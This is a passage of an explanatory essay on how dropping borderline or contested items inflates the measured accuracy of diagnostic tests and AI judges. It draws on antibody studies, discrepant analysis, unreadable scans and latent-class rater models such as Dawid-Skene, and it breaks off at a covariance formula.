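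The reference test was a neutralization assay, which measures how far a laboratory can dilute a person's blood serum before it stops blocking half of the infections in a dish of cells. For safety, the assay uses a different virus that carries the coronavirus's spike protein. The team counted values of 20 or more as positive. To imitate a developer's sample, the team removed the 241 people with values between 1 and 100 and recalculated everything for the other 615. It had set these limits in advance and ran the analysis only once, so it did not choose the most striking result from several attempts.

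| Test | Sensitivity, everyone | Sensitivity, clear cases | Specificity, everyone | Specificity, clear cases | Developer's sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 97.3%, 96.3% |
| The team's own test | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 96%, 99.3% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.8%, 99.98% |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.5%, 99.8% |

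When borderline cases were excluded, sensitivity rose by 10.6 points for the YHLO test, 9.0 for the team's own test, 6.1 for Roche's nucleoprotein test and about 2 for Roche's spike test. Specificity hardly changed, partly because it was already almost 99% or higher. The sensitivities for clear cases are all within about two points of the developers' figures, while those for everyone are 2 to 12 points lower. This suggests the developers' samples also lacked borderline cases, although the comparison is loose because the developers did not use this assay as their reference.

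The relation between inflation and the discarded share also holds for sensitivity, which is measured on the positive people alone. The YHLO test detected only about 64% of the positive people with borderline values if they made up a third of all positive people, and about 75% if they made up half.

Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. Because about 8.6% of the population had neutralizing antibodies, excluding the borderline cases raises the YHLO test's accuracy only from 98.2% to 99.2%, even though the number of positive people it misses falls from about 13 to about 4 per thousand people tested. Similarly, if a judge looks for rare harmful messages, dropping the contested ones might add a percentage point to its accuracy while hiding most of the violations it misses.

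The filter also made the tests look more alike. Their sensitivities ranged over 12 points in the full sample but only 4 among the clear cases. The gap between GPT-4 and the weaker judges in Zheng and colleagues' study shrank in a similar way when ties were left out. Among the clear cases, Roche's nucleoprotein test even scored higher than its spike test, but only by half a point, which could easily be chance. A filter that affects every test can still mislead a buyer choosing between them, because much of the better tests' advantage comes from the borderline cases.

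Some of the improvement may not be inflation. The neutralization assay also makes errors, which matter most near its cut-off. If a person's true value is 18 but the assay gives 22, an antibody test that correctly returns a negative result appears to have missed a case. Excluding the middle range removes these apparent errors along with the tests' real ones, so the tests may be somewhat better in the population than the full-sample figures suggest. Contested items present the same problem, since their reference labels are the most likely to be wrong.

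### How large the bias is across many studies

This bias is most extreme in studies that recruit severe cases and healthy controls separately. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns that such studies often include people whose true status is clearer than that of patients in clinical practice. A developer who tests an AI judge on correct answers and deliberately spoiled ones is running the same kind of study.

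To compare studies of different tests, researchers use the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4, or 16. If both are 90%, the ratio is 81. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the average ratio in studies with a certain flaw divided by the average in studies of the same tests without that flaw. A value of 1 means that the flaw makes no difference.

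In an early analysis of 184 studies, Lijmer and colleagues (1999) found that the diagnostic odds ratio was three times as high in studies that recruited cases and controls separately as in studies of ordinary patients, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021). Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) examined 487 other studies and estimated that the ratio was 4.9 times as high in those that used severe cases and healthy controls. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* (Ban, Emparanza and colleagues, 2016) reports a corresponding figure of 2.2 from 287 studies of prediction rules, which combine several facts about a patient into a probability.

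The last two columns below convert these ratios into percentages for tests whose sensitivity and specificity are equal.

| Estimate | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | What an 80% test would seem to score | What a 90% test would seem to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and colleagues | 2.2 (1.2–4.3) | 86% | 93% |
| Lijmer and colleagues | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 87% | 94% |
| Rutjes and colleagues | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 90% | 95% |

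A threefold increase in the diagnostic odds ratio corresponds to a gain of only seven percentage points for a test that is 80% accurate, and four for one that is 90% accurate. For the YHLO antibody test, removing the borderline cases multiplied the diagnostic odds ratio by nearly five. Filtering a population sample can therefore bias the results as much as recruiting extreme cases.

The estimate of 4.9 is much weaker evidence than the other two. It comes from five studies of only two diagnostic problems, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. The overestimate was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. In 37 other studies that recruited cases and controls separately but did not compare the severely ill with the healthy, Rutjes and colleagues found a ratio of only 1.1. That interval is also wide (0.4–3.4),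 but the result fits the idea that the overestimate comes from choosing people at the extremes. Ban and colleagues used a broader definition that covered any study that applied the prediction rule after the outcome was known, so their figure does not measure quite the same thing.

Less drastic selection can also matter. Rutjes and colleagues found a ratio of 1.5 when studies did not enrol every eligible patient in turn, and suggest that researchers may have left out the more complex cases. Pavlou and colleagues give a possible example from ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. A study of consecutive patients found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%, whereas studies of selected patients found a sensitivity of 100% and specificities of about 92% to 100%. Selection can also make a test look worse than it is if researchers leave out the obvious cases, perhaps because confirming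 them would require an invasive procedure.

*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that recruiting cases and controls separately affects accuracy, and that most biases change sensitivity more than specificity. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* is a recent example. Tests for IgM antibodies, which appear early in an infection, had a pooled sensitivity of 93.1% in studies that recruited cases and controls separately and 83.2% in the others. Specificity was 99.3% and 96.1%, respectively. For the longer-lasting IgG antibodies, however, sensitivity was almost the same in both groups of studies.

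Some tests show little effect. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* repeated its analysis without the four studies that had enrolled people nobody suspected of having the disease, and the results barely changed. The remaining five studies put sensitivity somewhere between 59% and 92%, a range too wide to reveal a modest bias. Still, the medical averages can't be used as a standard correction to a proxy's score, because the size of the bias depends on the test and on who is missing from the sample.

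### Results that nobody can read

A test may also fail to give a clear result. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, separates uninterpretable results, such as a blurred image, from intermediate ones, which are readable but fall between positive and negative. An intermediate result is indeterminate if it leaves the probability of disease unchanged. Researchers who want a simple table of positives and negatives often drop all of these unclear results.

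A three-by-two table keeps them by adding a row. Suppose 100 people with a disease and 100 without it have a scan:

| Scan result | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 85 | 10 |
| Unreadable | 10 | 20 |
| Negative | 5 | 70 |

Without the unreadable scans, sensitivity is 85 / 90, or 94%, and specificity is 70 / 80, or 88%. If we count every unreadable scan as an error, sensitivity falls to 85% and specificity to 70%. Researchers call the second calculation "intention to diagnose" because it includes everyone the doctors meant to diagnose. It is deliberately strict, but readers who prefer another rule can apply it to the table.

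The choice makes a large difference in studies of coronary CT angiography, a scan for narrowed heart arteries. Calcium deposits can make these scans unreadable. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) reanalysed 26 studies that reported unreadable scans separately, and compared four ways of handling them.

| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
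|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Ma and colleagues nevertheless defend exclusion. If a laboratory accidentally contaminates a urine sample, the lost result is not evidence about whether the test would have been right. Exclusion leaves sensitivity and specificity correct as long as, among people with the same true disease status, failures are unrelated to what the result would have been. In simulations that met this condition, exclusion was almost unbiased, while counting failures as errors understated both measures by roughly a tenth or more of their value. Even then, exclusion can distort the estimated prevalence of the disease. In the table of 200 people above, half have the disease, but 53% of those with readable scans do.

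The simulations assumed the condition, so they cannot show whether it holds for heart scans. I doubt it does, because calcium that ruins one image probably makes a slightly better image easier to misread. *A systematic review of the clinical effectiveness of 64-slice or higher computed tomography angiography* likewise describes unclear results as the most likely to be misclassified, and ranks excluding them as the least preferred option. For proxies, the condition is plausible if raters disagreed because one of them clicked the wrong button, but it fails if they disagreed because the item was hard and it is also hard for the proxy.

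A single study can lose many results this way. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, which examined candidates for a heart-valve replacement, 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. Accuracy was 87% without them and 66% with them. These percentages imply that the researchers' rule for classifying unreadable vessels was right for only about eight of the 78, so most of the fall reflects that rule rather than mistakes by people reading the scans. But a doctor still has to decide what to do about unreadable vessels, and the 87% figure does not account for them, although they made up more than a quarter of the vessels examined.

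In proxy validation, the closest equivalent of an unreadable scan is a tie declared by the judge, or a verdict that changes when the answers swap places. An extra row in the table can hold these cases. When humans disagree, the proxy has given an answer but the reference is unclear, so contested items need an extra column. If the judge can also declare ties, the table needs both the extra row and the extra column, which makes it three-by-three.

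Medical studies also lack reference results for some patients. Doctors often decide who needs an invasive heart examination partly from an earlier scan, so a study that counts only examined patients includes mostly people with abnormal scans. Pavlou and colleagues cite one such study, in which the scan had an apparent sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 13%. After a statistical correction, the figures were 65% and 67%. The correction assumes that examined and unexamined patients with the same scan result are otherwise alike. Developers cannot safely assume the same about items that raters agree on and items they dispute, because the disagreement is a sign that the items differ.

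### Rechecking only the conflicts

Researchers who suspect that their reference is imperfect sometimes run a third test, but only on the samples where the reference and the new test disagree. They then treat the third test's result as correct. This procedure, known as discrepant analysis, can raise the new test's score but never lower it.

Suppose a new test and the reference test agree on 80 of 100 samples. The researchers retest the other 20 with a third test, which agrees with the new test on eight.

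| First comparison | Samples | Retested | Decided for the new test | Counted as correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test matches reference | 80 | 0 | – | 80 |
| New test conflicts with reference | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 8 | 88 |

The score rises from 80% to 88%. The retests cover only samples that already count against the new test, so they can't lower its score, sensitivity or specificity. Reclassifying a false positive as a true positive raises both sensitivity and specificity, as does reclassifying a false negative as a true negative.

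The check left out the 80 samples in the top row, where the new test and the reference matched. If both were wrong on six of these, retesting all 100 samples with a perfect third test would have given the new test a score of (74 + 8) / 100, or 82%. The original 80% would then be slightly too low, because it counted the reference's mistakes against the new test, but the "corrected" 88% would be further from the truth.

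Even an inaccurate third test can inflate the new test's score. If the researchers settled the 20 conflicts by tossing a coin, the new test would be judged correct on about ten of them and score 90%. Retests can be noisy in practice, as *Comparison of BD MAX GBS and GenomEra GBS assays* found with two tests for streptococcal bacteria. The tests disagreed on 20 of 370 specimens, and the team ran both again on nearly all of those. Six specimens changed from positive to negative on one test, and six changed from negative to positive on the other. Conflicts tend to involve borderline samples, whose results are the least stable.

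Published evaluations show how much the procedure can raise measured accuracy. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* assessed a kit that tests for several sexually transmitted infections at once. The kit disagreed with the reference on 53 of 313 specimens, giving 83% agreement. A third test resolved 52 of the disagreements, 34 in the kit's favour, which would raise agreement to 94%. The kit's sensitivity for chlamydia rose from 67% against the original reference to a reported 77% after the retests. In *Evaluation of the QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, the new test and a rival disagreed 21 times, and further testing reclassified nine of the new test's apparent errors as correct results.

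Some of these reversals were surely justified, and rechecking conflicts is a good way to find out why two tests differ. The problem arises when the rechecked results are used in the score. *Evaluation of a fully automated "sample-to-result" PCR-based diagnostic test* avoided this by still counting every conflict as an error after rechecking it. *Diagnostic accuracy of LiquidArray MTB-XDR VER1.0*, which evaluates a tuberculosis test, likewise left its repeat results out of the main analysis and reported them in supplementary tables.

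Developers do the same thing when they ask people to recheck human labels only where they conflict with the judge's, as in the MT-Bench exercise where people reconsidered votes that differed from GPT-4's. This objection does not apply to a third annotator who settles disagreements between two human raters, because the raters' labels alone determine which items the annotator sees, and the annotator's decision can count for or against the judge. The procedure would become discrepant analysis if developers called in the annotator only when the judge disagreed with the raters.

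Another option is to give every sample the same set of tests. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a review of chlamydia and gonorrhoea testing, describes a study that ran four tests on every sample and counted a patient as infected if at least two were positive. This applies the same rule whether the tests agree or conflict. But the tests under evaluation also help determine the reference result, so a mistake that two of them share is counted as correct.

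### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The antibody study resembles an agreement filter more closely than the other medical examples do, because it began with a representative sample and removed the people in the middle of the range. Its filter was much more precise, though, because the neutralization assay gave every person a number showing how far they were from the cut-off. The assay was also a separate laboratory measurement from the antibody tests, run by people who did not know those tests' results. It supplied the reference as well as the filter, but the removed people had reference results too, so the team could calculate the effect of removing them.

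An agreement filter measures difficulty only by whether the raters who supply the reference labels agree, which is a crude measure. Two raters who guess on a hard yes-or-no item will still match half the time, so about half of such items stay in the agreed subset, and a careless click can remove an easy item. An agreement filter may therefore remove less of the difficulty than the antibody study's filter did, and inflate the score less. But some of the hard items that remain have wrong labels, which lower the score of a proxy that gets them right and raise the score of one that makes the same mistake as the raters. The antibody study provides no estimate of the inflation from shared mistakes, because people with values below 1 or above 100 are very unlikely to have the wrong reference result.

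A diagnosis also usually concerns a physical fact. Even if two doctors disagree about a scan, the artery is narrowed by some amount, and a better examination or the patient's later health may reveal it. The line between sick and healthy can be a convention, like the cut-off of 20 in the antibody study, but the quantity being measured is real. Some AI judging tasks are similar, such as deciding whether an agent's answer about a log matches what happened. But no later examination can establish whether a reply was too blunt, or which alert setting a simulated customer should have chosen if the instructions leave it open. For judgments like these, the medical evidence still shows that dropping the intermediate cases makes a test easier, but not what the proxy's accuracy on the dropped items should have been.

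## Estimating accuracy without a known truth: latent-class rater models

Doctors who evaluate a new test often have no reliable reference to compare it with. Statisticians instead estimate the error rates of all the tests at once, including the reference, from how often the tests agree. Latent-class rater models do this by treating the true label as unobserved, or "latent". They use every item, including the contested ones. They can also be used to calculate how an agreement filter changes a proxy's score, and under their usual assumption the filter distorts the score only slightly.

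### From a true label to a set of ratings

Suppose several raters, including an AI proxy, each decide whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable. A latent-class model has one parameter for the prevalence of acceptable answers, π, and two for each rater, sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among answers with the same true label, one rater's errors are unrelated to another's. For example, if a person wrongly rejects an acceptable answer, the proxy is no more likely to reject it than any other acceptable answer.

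This assumption allows us to multiply probabilities. With three raters, the probability that the first two say "yes" and the third says "no" is

P(yes, yes, no) = π × Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃

The first term covers acceptable answers, which the third rater wrongly rejects. The second covers unacceptable answers, which the first two wrongly accept. The likelihood of a whole set of ratings is the product of such sums over all items:

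L = ∏ᵢ [π × ∏ⱼ P(xᵢⱼ | positive) + (1 − π) × ∏ⱼ P(xᵢⱼ | negative)]

where xᵢⱼ is rater j's label for item i. Fitting the model means finding the prevalence and error rates that make L as large as possible.

Dividing the first of these two terms by their sum gives the probability that a particular item is positive. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a case in which this probability contradicts the majority vote. A fifth of the items are positive. Two raters, who mislabel 40% and 30% of negative items as positive, call an item positive. A third, more accurate rater calls it negative. The two terms come to 0.00975 and 0.0768, so the item has an 11% chance of being positive.

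### Dawid and Skene's method

When fitting the model, we need the true labels to calculate the error rates, but we also need the error rates to infer the true labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem in patient records, where the patient's true answer to a question is unknown. It uses expectation-maximization (EM), which starts with a rough guess at the labels and then alternates between the two calculations.

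Here are six invented items with two human raters and a proxy. The starting guess is the share of raters who said "yes".

| Item | Rater A | Rater B | Proxy | Starting probability of "yes" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 67% | 89% |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 67% | 78% |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 33% | 12% |
| 5 | no | no | no | 0% | 2% |
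| 6 | no | no | no | 0% | 2% |

The first step counts each starting probability as a fraction of a positive item. These fractions add up to 2.67 positive items out of six, a prevalence of 44%. Rater A said "yes" to items 1, 2 and 3, which contain 2.33 of those 2.67 positives, so A's sensitivity is 87.5%. The same calculation gives 62.5% for B and 75% for the proxy. The specificities of A, B and the proxy are 80%, 90% and 70%, respectively.

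The second step uses these rates to update each item's probability of being positive. For item 2, the term for a positive item is 0.444 × 0.875 × 0.625 × 0.25 = 0.0608, and the term for a negative item is 0.556 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.0078. Its probability is therefore 0.0608 / 0.0686, or 89%. Item 3 also has two "yes" votes out of three, but its probability is only 78% because B, who rarely accepts a bad answer, did not vote "yes" on it.

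The next round recalculates the error rates from the new probabilities. A's sensitivity rises to 95% and the proxy's falls to 67%. The rounds continue until the figures stop changing, a process Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure". Six items are far too few for a stable result, but the steps are the same for six thousand. With more than two possible labels, each rater has a table that gives the probability of each label for each true category.

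In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) applied the model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists independently looked for pleural thickening, scarring of the membrane around the lungs.

| Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1,513 |
| no | no | yes | 21 |
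| no | yes | no | 59 |
| no | yes | yes | 11 |
| yes | no | no | 23 |
| yes | no | yes | 19 |
| yes | yes | no | 12 |
| yes | yes | yes | 34 |

The model estimated the prevalence at 5.4% and the readers' sensitivities at 76.5%, 64.4% and 74.9%, with specificities between 96.5% and 99.0%. Treating the majority vote as the truth would have raised the sensitivities by about ten points, to 85.5%, 75.0% and 84.2%, partly because each reader's own vote helps to decide the majority. The model's sensitivity estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 points, because so few of the men had the condition.

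### Why two raters are not enough

The data can determine the error rates only if they provide at least as many independent quantities as there are unknowns. R raters choosing between two labels can produce 2^R patterns of answers. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so 2^R − 1 of them are free to vary. The unknowns are the prevalence and two error rates per rater, or 2R + 1 in total.

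| Raters | Free shares in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

Walter (1984) explains in *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* that we cannot recover two raters' error rates, because their answers supply only three figures for five unknowns. Suppose half of all items are positive and two people are each right 85% of the time. Both say "yes" to 37.25% of items and both say "no" to another 37.25%. They disagree on the rest, with each person giving the only "yes" on 12.75%. The table would be the same if the first person were always right and the second were right 74.5% of the time. Collecting more items would not distinguish these two cases.

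One option is to fix some of the unknowns in advance. Developers do this implicitly when they score a proxy against a single person's labels, because they set that person's error rates to zero. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, warn that this exaggerates the new test's errors. Their example is a computer diagnosis, an early kind of AI proxy, which researchers had compared with a physician's diagnosis as if the physician were always right.

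Another way is to count the proxy as a third rater, which gives seven figures for seven unknowns. The calculation is short if each rater is equally accurate on positive and negative items. Two raters with accuracies a₁ and a₂ then match on a share m = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of the items, which rearranges to

2m − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, and the three equations can be solved for the proxy's accuracy, p:

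2p − 1 = √[(2m₁ − 1) × (2m₂ − 1) / (2m₁₂ − 1)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the rates at which the proxy agrees with each of the two people, and m₁₂ is the rate at which the people agree with each other. If the proxy matches each person on 78% of items and they match each other on 74.5%, then 2p − 1 = √(0.56 × 0.56 / 0.49) = 0.8, and the proxy is right 90% of the time. The calculation uses every item and doesn't require true labels.

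On MT-Bench without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of first-turn questions, and people agreed with each other on 81%. The formula would put GPT-4's accuracy at 94% and people's at only 89%. Those estimates are correct only if each comparison has a right answer and GPT-4 and people err independently. If both tend to prefer a longer answer that is actually worse, the formula counts their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

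With three raters and two error rates each, the model has no degrees of freedom left to test whether the raters err independently. Walter and Irwig acknowledge this problem in their X-ray example. Reader 2 may have been less accurate than the others, or readers 1 and 3 may have made the same mistakes, which would make reader 2 look worse. A fourth rater leaves six degrees of freedom, so researchers can test whether the model fits. The test may miss shared errors, and a poor fit may have other causes, but being able to run it is a reason to have at least three people label the items used to validate a proxy, with the proxy as the fourth rater. Walter and Irwig recommend three to five raters in total.

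Counting is also not quite enough. Swapping the meanings of "positive" and "negative" and adjusting the rates to match leaves the likelihood unchanged. We therefore cannot use a fitted model to tell a group of good raters from a group that is usually wrong, unless we assume that the raters do better than chance.

### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter found a design that needs only two raters, which in their case are tests. They apply both tests to two populations with different prevalences and assume that each test has the same error rates in both populations. Each population supplies three independent figures, which gives six figures to estimate six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences.

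They tried it on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The two populations were 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a Missouri sanatorium.

| Mantoux, Tine | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, positive | 14 | 887 |
| Positive, negative | 4 | 31 |
| Negative, positive | 9 | 37 |
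| Negative, negative | 528 | 367 |

The estimated prevalences were 2.7% and 71.7%. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%, with false-positive rates of 0.7% and 1.6%. The paper checks these estimates against results for 362 patients with tuberculosis proved by laboratory culture. Among them, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates, although these patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data.

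The design could suit a developer who can afford only one human rater. The rater and the judge would both mark answers from two populations, perhaps a strong chatbot and a weak one. But the judge's error rates would have to be the same for both chatbots, which is doubtful if the weak chatbot's mistakes are more obvious. In a medical parallel that Walter and Irwig mention, one researcher expected a test for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis to miss fewer cases where the disease was common, because infections there would be heavier.

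Conditional independence is also questionable here. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the tests in their own example both look for a skin reaction on the arm. A person and a language model that read the same answer are probably closer to the two skin tests.

### What an agreement filter does under this model

Suppose the model is correct and developers keep only the items on which two people agree. Once the true label is fixed, the people's answers tell nothing about the proxy's, and neither does the fact that they match. Hence

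P(proxy says yes | positive, people agree) = P(proxy says yes | positive)

and the same holds for negative items. The proxy's true sensitivity and specificity on the agreed subset are therefore the same as on all the items. Its overall accuracy can change only if the filter changes the mix of positive and negative items.

The filter keeps a share Se₁Se₂ + (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) of the positive items and Sp₁Sp₂ + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) of the negative ones. If people are equally accurate on both kinds, these shares are equal and the mix stays the same. Suppose two people are right 85% of the time on both kinds of item and a proxy is right 90% of the time. The people are both right on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of items and both wrong on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. They agree on 74.5%, and 97.0% of the agreed labels are correct. The proxy's score on the agreed subset is then

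0.970 × 0.90 + 0.030 × 0.10 = 87.6%

The second term covers items where the proxy makes the same mistake as both people. The proxy scores only 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78.0% against one person's labels for all the items.

| Reference label | Items kept | Reference labels that are correct | Score of a proxy that is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 100% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Majority of three people | 100% | 93.9% | 85.1% |
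| Two people who agree | 74.5% | 97.0% | 87.6% |
| Three people who agree | 61.8% | 99.5% | 89.6% |

The best defence of dropping contested items is that it removes many of the wrong human labels, which brings the score closer to the truth than a single rater or a majority vote does. In this symmetric case, it also never overstates the accuracy of a better-than-chance proxy. Every score in the table is below the true accuracy of 90%, so the inflation is negative.

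The X-ray data show how large the benefit can be. Suppose reader 3 is the proxy. Reader 3 found thickening in 39% of the men reader 2 marked positive and in 60% of those reader 1 marked positive. Among the 46 men both readers marked positive, reader 3 found thickening in 34, or 74%, which is close to the latent-class estimate of 75% for reader 3's sensitivity. The match does not prove that the filter works, because the estimate also depends on the readers making independent errors. But if that assumption holds, either reader alone would have been a very poor reference.

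The filter also changes the proportion of men with the condition. The readers were much better at recognising healthy lungs than thickening, so by the model's estimates the filter keeps 95% of the men without thickening but only 58% of those with it. Prevalence falls from 5.4% to 3.3%, and reader 3's true accuracy is 98.2% on the retained men compared with 97.7% on everyone. If half the men had thickening, the effect would be larger, with reader 3's accuracy rising from 87% on everyone to 90% on the retained men. Developers can avoid this distortion by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately and weighting them by the prevalence among all items.

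Even under the model, though, the filter is not the best choice. In the 1980s, Marshall and Graham proposed a similar filter for epidemiology, which measured the link between an exposure and a disease using only people whose two exposure assessments matched. Walter and Irwig report that this gives a biased result, whereas fitting a latent-class model to everyone does not, at least in large samples. Some of the matching assessments are still wrong, just as 3% of the agreed labels are in the example above. The formula for three raters also avoids this error, and from the same two people's labels on every item it recovers the proxy's accuracy of 90% exactly, while the filter gives 87.6%.

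The defence depends on conditional independence. In the model, two people disagree about an item because one of them happened to make an error, so their disagreement doesn't indicate that the proxy is more likely to get the item wrong. The defence fails if some items are hard for both people and the proxy.

### Combining AI judges on small evaluation sets

Developers now use latent-class models to combine the scores of several AI judges. A plain average gives a weak judge as much influence as a strong one. Dawid and Skene's model can give the weak judge less, but on a five-point scale it needs a table of 25 probabilities for each judge. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, argues that typical evaluation sets are too small to fill these tables. A quarter of the cells contained fewer than five observations with the 1,600 news summaries of the SummEval benchmark, and 86% did with 50 summaries.

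AGORA replaces the table with a few numbers. Each item i has a hidden quality θᵢ on a continuous scale, and the probability that judge j gives it a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αⱼθᵢ − βⱼₖ)))

αⱼ measures how sharply the judge's scores rise with quality, and the thresholds βⱼₖ measure how strict the judge is. A judge on a five-point scale needs one α and four thresholds, five numbers in all. There is no saving for yes-or-no ratings, where both models need two numbers per judge. The method pulls α towards zero for judges whose scores are only weakly related to quality, which reduces their influence.

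Ahn tested the method on summaries, chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) and English-to-German translations (WMT22). The main group was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models. No method used human labels to combine the scores. The figures below are rank correlations between the combined scores and human ratings, where 1 means both put the items in the same order.

| Benchmark and number of items | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
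|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| SummEval, 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat, 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Topical-Chat, 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| WMT22, 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| WMT22, 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

AGORA and Dawid-Skene are practically tied on the full SummEval set, but with 50 items Dawid-Skene loses most of its lead over the plain average. This pattern does not depend on the choice of judges. Across 60 random groups of five judges, AGORA beat Dawid-Skene on 50 items in 98% of groups on SummEval and in all of them on Topical-Chat. AGORA was also less affected by judges that gave random scores. When Ahn added up to eight of them, the plain average on SummEval fell from 0.536 to 0.436 and Dawid-Skene from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

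The gains are small compared with the differences between judges. One model outside the main group, gemma-4-31B, scored 0.566 on SummEval by itself, more than AGORA achieved with the five judges together. Combining judges still helped when all of them were good, as AGORA with the five best beat gemma by 0.015 to 0.046.

AGORA's weights also roughly indicated which judges were best, with a correlation of 0.65 to 0.82 between the weights and how well each of 14 judges matched human ratings. The weights could help a developer choose judges before paying for human labels, but they cannot replace the labels because they come only from agreement among the judges. Rank correlation also differs from accuracy, since a judge that scored every answer one point too high would still rank the answers correctly.

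### Ten answers from the same judge

A cheaper way to get several ratings is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers can differ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) examined whether such answers can count as separate raters. Seven open-weight models judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, one of which withheld the reference answer, making 52,500 judgements. The items also had human labels for comparison.

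The repeated judgements were far from independent. If ρ is the correlation between two judgements of the same item, among items with the same true label, then N judgements contain as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For the model Qwen3-8B with the standard prompt, ρ was 0.711 on the easier set of 150 items, so ten judgements were worth 1.35 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.41. Across all the models and prompts on that set, ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

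On such data, a latent-class model that assumes independence treats a judge's consistency as accuracy, because a judge tends to say "yes" to an item nearly every time or hardly ever. The model underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and item set, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts never contained the figure calculated from human labels.

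Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial model instead. It gives every item its own probability of a "yes", drawn from a bell-shaped or U-shaped beta distribution whose average depends on the true label. This adds only one unknown, ρ, but raises the number of judgements needed per item from three to five. On the easier set, the new intervals contained the human-derived figure in 19 of 21 cases, largely because they were wide. They spanned 53 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the old model. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and ten judgements per item, the beta-binomial model still underestimated the sum of the error rates, which was 25%, by about 19 percentage points.

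Human labels were more useful than extra judgements. In the 35 cases where the judge did better than chance, labelling a tenth of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The labelled items had nearly the same mix of right and wrong answers as the whole set, which exaggerates the benefit, but a simulation that chose the items to label at random gave a similar result. The labels did not improve the classification of the remaining items.

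The high correlations mean that a judge's errors recur on the same items. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) point out in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that Dawid and Skene's model does not account for such differences between items, and they add a difficulty parameter for each item.

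## How shared difficulty inflates accuracy, and by how much

People disagree more often about items they find hard, so an agreement filter tends to remove those items. When the same items are also hard for the proxy, the remaining test is too easy. The size of the effect depends on how closely the items that are hard for the proxy match those that are hard for the human raters.

### The covariance formula

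Let x be an item's difficulty, g(x) the probability that the human raters agree on an item of that difficulty, and a(x) the proxy's accuracy on such items. Let E denote the average over all items. The filter keeps a share E[g] of the items, and the proxy's true accuracy is E[a].

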